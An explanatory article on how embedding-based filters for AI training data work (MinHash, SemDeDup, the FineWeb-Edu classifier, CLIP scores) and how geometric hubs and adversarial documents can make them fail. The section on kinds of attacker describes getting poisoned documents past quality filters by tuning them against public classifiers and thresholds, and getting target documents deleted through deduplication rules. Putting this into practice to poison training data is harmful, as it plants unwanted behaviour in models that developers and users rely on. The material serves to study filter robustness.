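# How embedding-based filtering of AI training data can fail: geometric artifacts and adversarial documents

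## How embeddings decide what a model is trained on

Embedding-based filtering is a family of methods for choosing the training data of AI models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from trillions of words of text, and image models learn from billions of captioned pictures. Most of this data comes from the open web, where much of the material is repetitive, badly written or harmful. Developers therefore discard most of what they collect, and at this scale only software can check each item. To filter items by what they are about, software can convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and do arithmetic on the list.

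Developers use embeddings to decide whether an item nearly duplicates another, is good enough to train on, or is harmful. They make each decision by comparing a score with a cut-off. The score may reflect something other than meaning, and someone who knows how the filter works may write a document that gets the score they want. Most pipelines also include steps that don't use embeddings, and findings about one kind of step often don't apply to the other.

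### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The network that produces an embedding is an encoder. Its developers train it so that items with similar meanings receive similar lists, usually of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, with similar items pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For embeddings a and b it is

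cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle, which is how unrelated items ideally stand to each other.

Suppose an encoder assigns the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) to "The cat slept on the sofa", (4, 3) to "A kitten dozed on the couch" and (4, −3) to "Interest rates rose in March". Each vector has length 5, so the similarity of two sentences is the sum of the products of their coordinates divided by 5 × 5 = 25. The two cat sentences have a similarity of (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while the first cat sentence and the one about interest rates have a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The cat sentences share no nouns or verbs, so a program that compared wording would find little to connect them.

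A filter compares such a score with a keep threshold, the score that separates the items it keeps from those it removes. The effect of high similarity depends on the filter. A duplicate filter removes a document that is too similar to another, while a caption filter removes a picture that is not similar enough to its caption. An item that lies close to unusually many others, known as a hub, can therefore be removed by one filter and kept by another.

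### From web page to training set

A curation pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw web pages into a training set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents one from end to end. The pipeline started with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracted each page's main text and dropped the page if its address was on a blocklist of adult sites, if a language classifier gave English a score below 0.65, or if rules about quality and repetition flagged the text. About 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further hand-written rules reduced it to 15 trillion. These rules drop, for example, any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, or where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters.

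The resulting dataset, FineWeb, is built without a general-purpose encoder. A quality classifier then uses embeddings to select a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens, called FineWeb-Edu, which removes more than 90% of FineWeb's tokens.

FineWeb removes duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two documents share. The program takes every run of five consecutive words in a document, applies 112 hash functions (fixed rules that scramble text into numbers) and records the smallest output of each function. If two documents have a share s of their runs in common, they agree on any one of these minimum values with probability s. Penedo and colleagues sorted the 112 values into 14 buckets of eight and counted two documents as duplicates if they agreed on all eight values in at least one bucket. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when s is 0.75 and about 5% when s is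 0.5. A thorough paraphrase shares few five-word runs with its original, so it passes no matter how close its meaning is.

MinHash remains the common choice. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the approach to many languages, describes deduplication by MinHash alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that rules and a language classifier reduced the web documents for the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma 3 dataset from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion, and that removing exact copies, MinHash duplicates and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes exact hashing, then MinHash, then a check of edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. An attack on sentence encoders would not affect any of these deduplication steps, but it may still affect a quality classifier later in the same pipeline.

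### Removing near-duplicates

Deduplication that compares wording can miss similar pages generated from templates. The report on the language model *GLM-4.5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2025) describes finding many such web pages, which had high quality scores and which MinHash could not remove. The developers then used semantic deduplication, which removes items whose embeddings are nearly the same even where the wording differs.

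The method they used is SemDeDup, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, developed at Meta AI and Stanford. It works as follows:

1. An encoder embeds every item. For images the researchers used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that embeds pictures and text in one space. For text they used a small language model, OPT, and took its final-layer output at the last token of the document.
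2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. The researchers chose 50,000 clusters for images and 11,000 for text.
3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Two items count as semantic duplicates if their similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the developer picks.
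5. From each group of duplicates the program keeps the item with the lowest similarity to the cluster's centre, and deletes the rest.

Clustering saves computation. Comparing all pairs among 440 million images would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, and clustering cuts that number by a factor of tens of thousands. However, near-duplicates on opposite sides of a cluster boundary are never compared, so both stay in the dataset.

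For example, NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, a manual page for the company's data-curation software, gives five embeddings of length 1 and sets ε to 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the five documents in the table all fall into one cluster. The cluster's centre is then the average of their embeddings, (0.392, 0.448, 0.200, 0.056).

| Document | Embedding | Similarity to centre | Duplicate of | Outcome |
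|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shoe advertisement | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.622 | B (0.96) | kept |
| B: same advertisement, another city | (0.96, 0.28, 0, 0) | 0.796 | A (0.96) | removed |
| C: soup recipe | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.711 | E (0.96) | removed |
| D: court ruling | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.317 | none | kept |
| E: soup recipe, reworded | (0, 0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.707 | C (0.96) | kept |

Only two pairs exceed 0.9. NVIDIA describes the program as preferring earlier documents to later ones, so it removes E and keeps C. In practice, the software sorts each cluster first. The default order, which NVIDIA calls "hard", puts the items farthest from the centre first and so favours keeping them; the "easy" option reverses this. A survives because it lies farther from the centre than B. The recipes are almost equally far out, and a difference of 0.004 determines which of them a model will be trained on.

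For ordinary data, it hardly matters which duplicate is kept from each group. Abbas and colleagues trained three image–text models, each on 40% of an image collection, keeping the item farthest from the group's centre, a random item or the nearest item. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was 66.9%, 66.9% and 66.7%, respectively. But these figures are averages over harmless duplicates. If one member of a group is a planted document, the selection rule determines whether that document or a harmless one from the same group enters training.

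NVIDIA's software can also delete a document for being too similar to a neighbour that it deletes too. Suppose the embeddings of three documents lie in a row, 20 degrees apart. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.94, but the two outer documents have a similarity of only 0.77. If the threshold is 0.9 and the documents are ranked in that order, the software deletes the second document because it is too similar to the first, and the third because it is too similar to the second. No surviving document is similar enough to the third to count as its duplicate.

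How much the method removes depends on ε. Abbas and colleagues chose it by trying values on a tenth of the clusters until the dataset reached the size they wanted, not by defining what counts as a duplicate. On a 440-million-image subset of LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, they could remove 37% of the data without lowering ImageNet accuracy, and 50% while losing less than half a percentage point. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. The gains on text were smaller. On C4, a web corpus that earlier filtering had already cleaned, SemDeDup matched an older text-matching method while keeping 80% of the documents instead of 96%.

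In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) found dense clusters of templated web text, such as advertisements for Nike shoes, that MinHash had not removed. Their method first runs SemDeDup and keeps 75% of the documents. It then clusters the remaining documents again, so that the templates no longer form their own clusters, and discards the documents nearest to the new centres, which are the most typical. With a quarter of the source documents selected this way, a language model of 6.7 billion parameters reached the baseline's performance in 20% fewer training steps. Both stages favour documents far from the centres. This is a sensible way to get variety from ordinary web text, but it also means that neither stage removes a document for being odd.

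Developers have since applied SemDeDup outside general web text. NVIDIA, in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), used it on video with 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of the training data. It chose which copy to keep by resolution, not by distance from the cluster centre. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, combined MinHash with SemDeDup and removed about 80% of the documents, but SemDeDup's share of that reduction is unknown. For web text, *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes overlapping wording first and semantic duplicates second. Its developers argue that a fixed similarity threshold such as 0.95 deletes too many technical documents, because papers in a specialised field share so much terminology that their embeddings are close together. They instead add up penalties over several matches, so a single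 match is not enough to discard a document.

### Scoring quality

For captioned images, quality mostly means that the caption fits the picture. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings, called the CLIP score, measures this fit. (The evaluation metric CLIPScore is this value times 2.5.) Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, computed the score for captioned images from Common Crawl with a public version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. They removed English pairs scoring below 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring below 0.26, which eliminated around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The remaining English pairs make up LAION-2B. For an earlier release, Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, reported a threshold of 0.3, which the team chose with the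 help of human judgement.

A similarity threshold is meaningful only for one encoder and one kind of comparison. Under CLIP, a cosine similarity of 0.28 (an angle of about 74 degrees) counts as a match between an image and a caption, but the same value would be useless as evidence that two texts are duplicates.

FineWeb-Edu shows how the same idea works for text. Penedo and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their educational value at school level. Running so large a model over the whole of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a cheap imitation. It consists of a public text encoder, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which they left unchanged, and a single scoring layer on top. The layer computes

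score = w · e + b,

where e is the document's embedding, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. The program rounds the result to a whole number and keeps the document if it is 3 or more, so anything just above 2.5 is enough. In geometric terms the layer draws a flat boundary through the embedding space, and a document's fate depends only on how far it lies in the direction of w. The encoder takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so the score of a long page may rest on its opening.

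On 50,000 pages held back from training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. A page counts as worth keeping if Llama rated it 3 or higher. F1 combines the share of kept pages that are worth keeping with the share of pages worth keeping that the classifier kept. The score therefore reflects only disagreements with Llama, whose ratings the classifier was trained to predict, and doesn't account for any errors in the ratings themselves.

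Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether writing style also affects the score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. The mean score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two NVIDIA classifiers that use the same encoder rose more, from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from rejection to acceptance at a threshold of 3. The test used a real training-data filter and a plain change of style, with no attempt to optimise anything. It is less clear whether each reversal is a mistake, because other researchers rewrite web text in this style on purpose to help models learn better, and the rewriting model may also have altered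 some content. The stronger evidence of a fault comes from human raters, who scored 100 of the documents by the same criteria and gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the Llama model did. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller elsewhere.

Newer classifiers raise a similar doubt. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers built on the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa transfer from one language to another. The paper leaves open whether they learned quality itself or formatting that their good examples shared, such as Wikipedia markup.

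Many text pipelines use something simpler. fastText is a small classifier that stores one vector for each word (and often for short word sequences), averages the vectors of a document and applies a scoring layer to the average. It learns the vectors and the layer together for the task at hand. Since averaging and scoring are both linear, the document's score, before the program converts it into a probability, is the average of fixed contributions from its words:

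score = (1/n) · (w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · vₙ).

If a page's 200 words contribute −1 on average, and someone appends 200 words that contribute +3 on average, the whole page averages +1. Word order has almost no effect. The average of the word vectors is an embedding in the broad sense, but its space serves only one classifier, so geometric findings about general-purpose sentence encoders may not hold there.

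The best-known classifier of this type comes from DCLM, a 2024 project for comparing recipes for training data. The Dolma 3 classifier follows it closely. Dolma 3's examples of good text include OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from an internet forum. Its examples of poor text are a sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier therefore scores documents by their resemblance to helpful answers, while FineWeb-Edu scores them by their value for teaching. Dolma 3 divides documents into 24 topics and splits each topic into 20 bands by score. It sets no single threshold for keeping documents at this stage, and later steps drop or repeat whole bands.

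*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) runs ten fastText classifiers and treats their scores only as a proxy for how well a model will later do on benchmarks. One of the ten imitates the FineWeb-Edu classifier with comparable accuracy, but it averages word vectors, whereas the original uses a sentence encoder. A result reported under the name FineWeb-Edu may therefore concern either design. A pipeline can also use both. For the language model *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University added a DCLM-style classifier based on sentence embeddings to find good pages that their standard classifiers had not selected. A classifier used this way can only add documents to the training data.

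### Removing harmful material

One way to filter harmful content is to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on their embeddings, much as was done for FineWeb-Edu. Schuhmann and colleagues applied two such classifiers to LAION-5B, both using CLIP embeddings. One detects sexual content, and the other, Q16, detects a broad range of inappropriate images. The sexual-content classifier flagged about 3% of the images.

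The other way needs few or no labelled examples. The developer writes a short description of an unwanted concept, embeds it with CLIP's text encoder and measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and that of each image. The developer then treats images above a chosen similarity as instances of the concept. The developer can also compare a document with known harmful documents in the same way. A high score here counts against an item, unlike in CLIP-score filtering, so a harmful image passes both filters only if its embedding is close to that of its caption and not too close to that of any unwanted concept.

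Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content. They tagged other offensive images but left them in the dataset, so that users could choose whether to remove them. They warned that automated filters of this kind would miss some harmful images and remove some harmless ones.

### Kinds of failure and of attacker

If a filter wrongly keeps a document, the model is trained on it, whereas wrongly removing one deprives the model of useful training data. The second error is harder to notice because nobody reviews the removed documents. Both can happen by accident. The high-scoring template pages in *GLM-4.5* are an example of the first error, and the crowded technical papers in *CuraWeb* are an example of the second.

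Filters that don't use embeddings make the same sorts of mistakes, so geometry may not be the cause when an embedding-based filter fails. When Penedo and colleagues ran MinHash deduplication across all 96 snapshots at once, it removed about 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They trained one model on the text that was kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text that was removed, and the model trained on the removed text performed better.

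An attacker usually wants the filter to keep a document, such as a poisoned one placed in training data to change how the model behaves. A small number of poisoned documents may be enough. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that people with an agenda could use the classifiers' bias toward Wikipedia style to get their text into training sets. An attacker could also use the rules of semantic deduplication to get someone else's document deleted. If the attacker's page is close enough to the target, in the same cluster but farther from the centre, the filter keeps that page and deletes the target.

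The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. Penedo and colleagues remark that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and an outsider can only guess at the filters behind most commercial models. Open pipelines make their filters public. Anyone can download the FineWeb-Edu classifier and its encoder and look up the threshold of 3. The CLIP model and 0.28 threshold used for LAION-2B are also public, as is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder used in *ManufactuBERT*. NVIDIA's manual lists its deduplication tool's default encoder (EmbeddingGemma-300m), default ε of 0.01 and default keep rule. For a quality classifier, an attacker needs only the classifier, its encoder and the threshold to score a draft privately, revise it and publish it once it passes.

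An attacker who does not know which encoder a filter uses has to hope that a document built for one encoder will also work on another. Abbas and colleagues deduplicated the same images with two CLIP models that had learned from different data, and training on the resulting datasets gave almost identical accuracy, 66.90% and 66.96%. This is only weak evidence that an attack would transfer, since two filters can be equally useful on average and still disagree about a particular document. Whether a document survives semantic deduplication also depends on which other documents share its cluster and where the cluster's centre lies, and both depend on the rest of the crawl. An attacker could estimate them by embedding a large sample of Common Crawl, but would still not know the threshold ε that a developer had tuned to reach a target dataset size.

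## Theory: hubs, shared directions and the filters they can affect

In a high-dimensional space, a few items, called hubs, often lie close to many others, including unrelated ones. Researchers in search and data mining studied hubs long before developers filtered training data with embeddings, and most of the theory and measurements come from those fields. A hub's effect on a filter depends on how the filter uses similarity. Some methods rank an item's neighbours, others compare a similarity with a threshold, and a quality classifier doesn't compare documents with each other.

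### Counting neighbours

Take a collection of n items, choose a number k, such as 10, and list the k nearest neighbours of every item. The neighbour count N_k(x) is the number of lists in which the item x appears. The lists have nk entries in total, so the average count is always exactly k, and one item can have a high count only if others have low ones. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured the unevenness of the counts by their skewness,

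S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³,

where E is the average over all items, μ is the mean count (equal to k) and σ is the standard deviation of the counts. A skewness of 0 means that the counts are spread evenly on both sides of the mean. A large positive value means that a few items have counts far above it, and this is what researchers mean by hubness. Items that appear in few or no lists are anti-hubs.

A small example with k = 1 has five points: the four corners of a square and its centre. The centre is the nearest neighbour of every corner. All four corners are equally close to the centre, so any one of them can be chosen as its nearest neighbour. The counts are then 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1, a variance of 2.4 and a skewness of about 1.3. The three corners with a count of 0 are anti-hubs.

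Because the formula cubes each deviation, a few extreme items can dominate the result. *GICDM* (2026) describes two alternatives: the share of items with a count of zero, and the average count of the top 1% of items divided by k. A third measure, the Robin Hood score, is the share of all list entries that would have to change to give every item the same count.

### Why high-dimensional data has hubs

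Hubs cannot form in low dimensions because a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space. This limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it has no practical effect on embeddings.

Room alone does not produce hubs, however. Radovanović and colleagues explain their origin with points drawn from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, a cloud that is densest at its centre. If a point lies at distance r from the centre, its average squared distance to the points of the cloud is

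r² + d.

A point near the centre is therefore closer, on average, to the other points. This is true in any number of dimensions, but it has little effect in three. Among 10,000 points in three dimensions, almost every point has others very close to it, and a distant central point cannot displace them from its list of nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, no point has others that close. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a 300-dimensional normal distribution. Most are around 25, and none is below 20. When distances are this similar, a small advantage in every comparison puts a central point on many lists.

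This advantage also grows with the number of dimensions. The typical distance from the centre increases roughly as √d, while its standard deviation stays at about 0.7. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre than a typical point is also closer to the rest of the cloud, on average by about 0.6 in 3 dimensions and about 0.96 in 100. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, this gap keeps widening. In their simulation with 10,000 points and k = 5, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. When they drew each coordinate uniformly from an interval, it was only 5.4 in 100 dimensions.

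In real data, hubness is more closely related to the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the items vary, than to the number of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension can be much the smaller of the two. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. They also shuffled the values within each column of a dataset, which preserves each column's distribution but breaks the relations between columns, and so raises the intrinsic dimension. On one dataset with 216 columns and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. An encoder with 768 outputs may therefore produce far less hubness than a simulation in 768 dimensions.

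Real data also tends to form clusters, and its hubs lie near cluster centres more than near the centre of the whole collection. Anti-hubs lie far from cluster centres and tend to look like outliers. Since SemDeDup and D4 favour documents far from cluster centres, they should tend to remove natural hubs and keep anti-hubs.

High dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs. Low and colleagues argued in 2013 that hubs come from differences in density, for example near the edge of the region that the data occupies, rather than from high intrinsic dimension itself. The simulations support this argument in one respect. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubness in normally distributed data when they used cosine similarity, which ignores distance from the origin, because the directions of such points are spread evenly over a sphere, where no place is more central than any other. Nielsen and Hansen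 (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, confirmed this with 10,000 points in 768 dimensions. Scaling every point to length 1 reduced the skewness from 11.6 to 0.4. When the points' mean was not at the origin, scaling helped only if they subtracted the mean first.

### Shared directions

The outputs of most encoders are off-centre in just this way. They lean towards a common direction, a property also known as anisotropy. Its effect on cosine similarity follows from a short calculation. Let e₁, …, eₙ be embeddings of length 1, and let m be their mean:

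m = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

For any other vector u of length 1, the average similarity between u and the collection is

(u · e₁ + u · e₂ + … + u · eₙ) / n = u · m = ‖m‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between u and m. The average is highest when u points along m, and it then equals ‖m‖. No item of any kind can have a higher average similarity to the collection. If u is instead each member of the collection in turn, averaging the results gives m · m = ‖m‖². This is the average similarity of two randomly chosen members (counting each item's similarity to itself, which makes almost no difference in a large collection).

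If the average pair of documents has a similarity of 0.49, then ‖m‖ is 0.7, and an item that points along m has an average similarity of 0.7 with all documents, whatever its text is about. Two random documents are typically about 61 degrees apart, while this item is about 46 degrees from a typical document.

Despite its high average similarity, the hub is not the nearest neighbour of every document. Each embedding is the sum of m and a remainder specific to that document. If the remainders are roughly at right angles to m, each has a squared length of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, and the similarity of two documents is 0.49 plus the dot product of their remainders. For another document to be closer than the hub, that dot product must exceed 0.21, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.41 between the remainders. Unrelated documents will rarely reach that, but documents on the same subject may. In a large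 collection, where most documents have at least ten others on the same subject, the hub may therefore appear in few lists of ten nearest neighbours. It is most likely to appear in the lists of documents that have no closely related documents in the collection.

The length of the mean varies widely between encoders. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured it for 38 text encoders on 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. The table gives five of their results and adds the square of each.

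| Encoder | Highest possible average similarity, ‖m‖ | Average similarity of two sentences, ‖m‖² | Use in data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.74 | |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | FineWeb-Edu quality classifier |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 | deduplication for ManufactuBERT |

The 38 encoders are not a representative sample, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors after seeing early results. The data therefore cannot show how common such encoders are. Ren and colleagues also did not measure EmbeddingGemma-300m, the default in NVIDIA's deduplication tool. The mean vector's direction seems to depend more on the encoder than on the text. For one multilingual encoder, the mean over ten languages had a cosine of 0.97 with the mean for English alone.

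### What a hub does to each kind of filter

Researchers defined hubness in terms of nearest-neighbour ranking, so filters that rank this way are inherently vulnerable to it. Suppose a developer has a set of good example texts and, for each one, adds the ten closest web documents to the training data. A hub is selected for many unrelated examples, while an anti-hub is never selected, however good it is. If a filter instead classifies a document by the labels of its nearest labelled examples, one mislabelled hub among those examples causes errors across many subjects, and a harmful example that is an anti-hub never helps the filter catch harmful documents. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, say that hubs spread their labels too widely and that the information in anti-hubs is lost.

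Semantic deduplication uses a similarity threshold instead of a ranking. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur when two points count as neighbours only if their distance is below a fixed limit. A threshold can return no neighbours, whereas a ranking always returns k, however distant they are. In the example above, the hub's average similarity of 0.7 is well below a duplicate threshold of 0.9, but some individual similarities could be higher. If the remainders vary equally in all of 768 dimensions, the hub's similarities have a standard deviation of about 0.026, so 0.9 is nearly eight standard deviations above the average. Even with ten times that variance along the shared direction, fewer than 1% of documents would reach 0.9 if the similarities were normally distributed.

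The margin is smaller for some encoders. With e5-small, a threshold of 0.9 is only 0.04 above the highest possible average, so a hub could exceed it for a sizeable share of documents. The hub would still exceed NVIDIA's default threshold of 0.99 for almost no documents.

A second exception arises because SemDeDup compares documents only within a cluster, so the relevant mean is the cluster's own, which is usually longer than the mean of the whole collection. Consider a cluster of specialised papers with an average pairwise similarity of 0.85. A paper at the centre has an average similarity of √0.85, or about 0.92, with the others. At a threshold of 0.9 it probably counts as a duplicate of most of them, although most of them are not duplicates of each other. The outcome depends on the order in which the program considers the documents. In NVIDIA's "hard" order the central paper comes last,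 so the program deletes it and removes no others because of it. In the "easy" order it comes first, and the program deletes most of the cluster. A program that merged all linked pairs into one group and kept a single document from each group would also delete most of the cluster. This happens with ordinary text and no attacker, and it resembles the over-deletion of technical papers that led CuraWeb's developers to abandon a fixed threshold.

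A linear quality classifier makes no comparison between documents. Its score, w · e + b, depends only on how far the embedding lies along w, a direction that may have little to do with m. An item that points along m has a score that differs from the average of the collection by

(1 − ‖m‖) (w · m̂),

where m̂ is m scaled to length 1. This can be positive or negative, so being a hub is no advantage in itself. For the FineWeb-Edu classifier one can say roughly how large the difference would have to be. The average FineWeb document scores about 1.2 and would need 2.5. If the embeddings have length 1 and their mean has a length of 0.76, as on Wikipedia sentences, a hub would pass only if w · m̂ were greater than about 5.4. The weights are public, so anyone can check.

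An item along the shared direction can cross a threshold that is low for its encoder. Suppose random pairs have an average similarity of 0.49, and a developer removes every document whose similarity to an unwanted concept is above 0.6. The item has a similarity of about 0.7 with almost any text, so the filter removes it almost regardless of the concept. If the developer instead uses the threshold to keep documents that resemble a set of good examples, the filter keeps the item. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a threshold of 0.6 would be strict, since no item can have an average similarity above 0.19 with other texts.

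CLIP scores are also exposed, because the thresholds are low and the comparison is between two kinds of data. Let t be a caption's embedding, x an image's embedding and m_x the mean of all image embeddings. The CLIP score is then

t · x = t · m_x + t · (x − m_x).

The first term is the same for every image, so it adds the same bonus or penalty to a caption's score in every pair. With a threshold of 0.28, as for LAION-2B, a few hundredths can determine whether the filter keeps a pair. The bonus is largest for a caption whose embedding points in the same direction as the mean of the image embeddings.

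*Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) gives a theorem about this case, which states that a point near the mean of its own kind of data is also closer, on average, to data of the other kind. This holds on average over captions that deviate from the caption mean equally in all directions, but not for every pair of captions. The average squared distance from a caption to the images depends on the caption's distance from the image mean, so a caption that lies far from the other captions but in the direction of the images can be closer to the images than a typical caption is. The paper also reports hubs in retrieval between text and images, video and audio, so natural hubs of this kind exist.

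*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (Sato, Kiyama and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a term that depends only on the text can affect CLIP's classifications. CLIP's image and text embeddings form separate groups, and some researchers try to improve the model by shifting the groups towards each other. Sato and colleagues shifted each group by half the gap between their means, then had CLIP classify images by choosing the class name with the most similar embedding. The shift gives each class name a bonus that is nearly independent of the image. Over ten datasets, the rank correlation between a class's bonus and the number of images assigned to it averaged 0.74, and CLIP reassigned many images it had previously classified correctly to classes with large bonuses. The paper distinguishes this effect from hubness among nearest neighbours, and the effect arose from a correction that LAION's filter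 does not apply. The result is evidence that a shared direction can change cross-modal decisions, but it doesn't measure how many captions in LAION passed the filter for this reason.

### How strong natural hubs are in text embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen measured hubness in four public models built on Sentence-BERT, a widely used design for text encoders. They used k = 10 and treated skewness above 3 as high. Skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups (18,846 posts from internet discussion groups), between 1.8 and 1.9 on AG News (127,600 news items), and between 2.0 and 2.1 on a tenth of Yahoo Answers (146,000 questions and answers). All four models had been trained on Yahoo Answers, which may have lowered their hubness on it.

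The high skewness values on 20 Newsgroups are largely due to faulty data. The collection includes 268 posts that are empty or contain only spaces and line breaks. Of these, 252 appeared in no neighbour list, but ten appeared in more than 100 each. This is probably because all the blank posts have the same embedding, so the nearest neighbours of each are other blank posts. If the software always breaks ties the same way, the same ten posts fill all 268 lists. Ten posts with counts near 268 would raise the skewness of a collection this size from 2 to about 7, if the other counts have a standard deviation of about 10. A curation pipeline would normally remove blank pages and exact copies before computing embeddings, so the values near 2 are probably more representative of the data a filter receives.

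By the Robin Hood score, 20 Newsgroups has the least hubness of the three datasets instead of the most, with scores between 0.35 and 0.39, compared with about 0.58 on AG News and about 0.68 on Yahoo Answers. Neighbour counts in the two larger collections were therefore very uneven, even though no item had an extreme count. Nielsen and Hansen caution that the score's normal level varies by dataset, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret.

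More recently, Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured hubs in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, a paper on security for document search. They embedded 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and biomedicine, with the encoder bge-large-en-v1.5, and tested the 1,000 that queries retrieved most often against 5,571 search queries and cluster centres. The median hub would enter the top ten results for 0.11% of them, or about six, and the hub at the 99th percentile for 0.29%, or about 16. An average document would enter the top ten for 0.01%, so the median hub would appear about eleven times as often as average but still be absent from nearly every list. This fits the calculation above, in which documents on the same subject crowd out the hub, though deliberately crafted hubs can be far stronger.

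Pathak and Sharma also tested whether hubs are simply texts with general content. They found that 1,500 definitions and overviews from the same collection were no more hub-like than random documents, so a developer can't expect to find natural hubs by looking for general-sounding text. The encoder and the newest of the four others they compared date from 2023, so the result may not hold for the latest encoders.

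### When hubs are legitimate

Hubs are not always errors. To predict the next token in a passage, a language model compares an internal vector with one vector for every token in its vocabulary and uses the results to give each token a probability. Nielsen and colleagues treated the ten most probable tokens as the passage's nearest neighbours and counted how often each token appeared in these top-ten lists. They tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on three sets of 50,000 short passages. The skewness of the counts was above 40 in every case, far higher than for any of the text encoders, and every model had at least one token that appeared in more than 10,000 lists.

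These hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which really are likely continuations of many passages, so removing them would make the predictions worse. On passages from Pile10k, a general text collection, the model Pythia's first choice was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. The hubs also varied with the kind of text. Their counts on Pile10k had a rank correlation of 0.71 with token frequencies in that collection, but only 0.25 with frequencies in a collection of books.

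Nielsen and colleagues prove that next-token probabilities avoid the crowding of distances that produces meaningless hubs, unless the model assigns all tokens about the same probability. They give no such guarantee for comparisons between the vectors of two passages, which semantic deduplication relies on, and they found meaningless hubs when they made such comparisons. A document can still have many close neighbours for a good reason, such as when a website publishes thousands of pages from one template. A high neighbour count alone does not distinguish that case from an artifact, so someone has to look at the neighbours.

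### Reducing hubness

The simplest remedy for a shared direction is to remove it. Ren and colleagues subtract from each embedding its component along m and scale the result back to length 1. On a benchmark of several hundred tasks, this clearly improved classification for 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly worsened it for none. The gains were small. Averaged over all kinds of tasks, scores rose by 0.69 percentage points for snowflake-arctic-embed-m and 0.23 for bge-base-en-v1.5. A more drastic correction called whitening, which equalises the variation in every direction, lowered the scores of all five encoders they tested by 0.6 to 5.2 points, so some of the unevenness evidently carries useful information.

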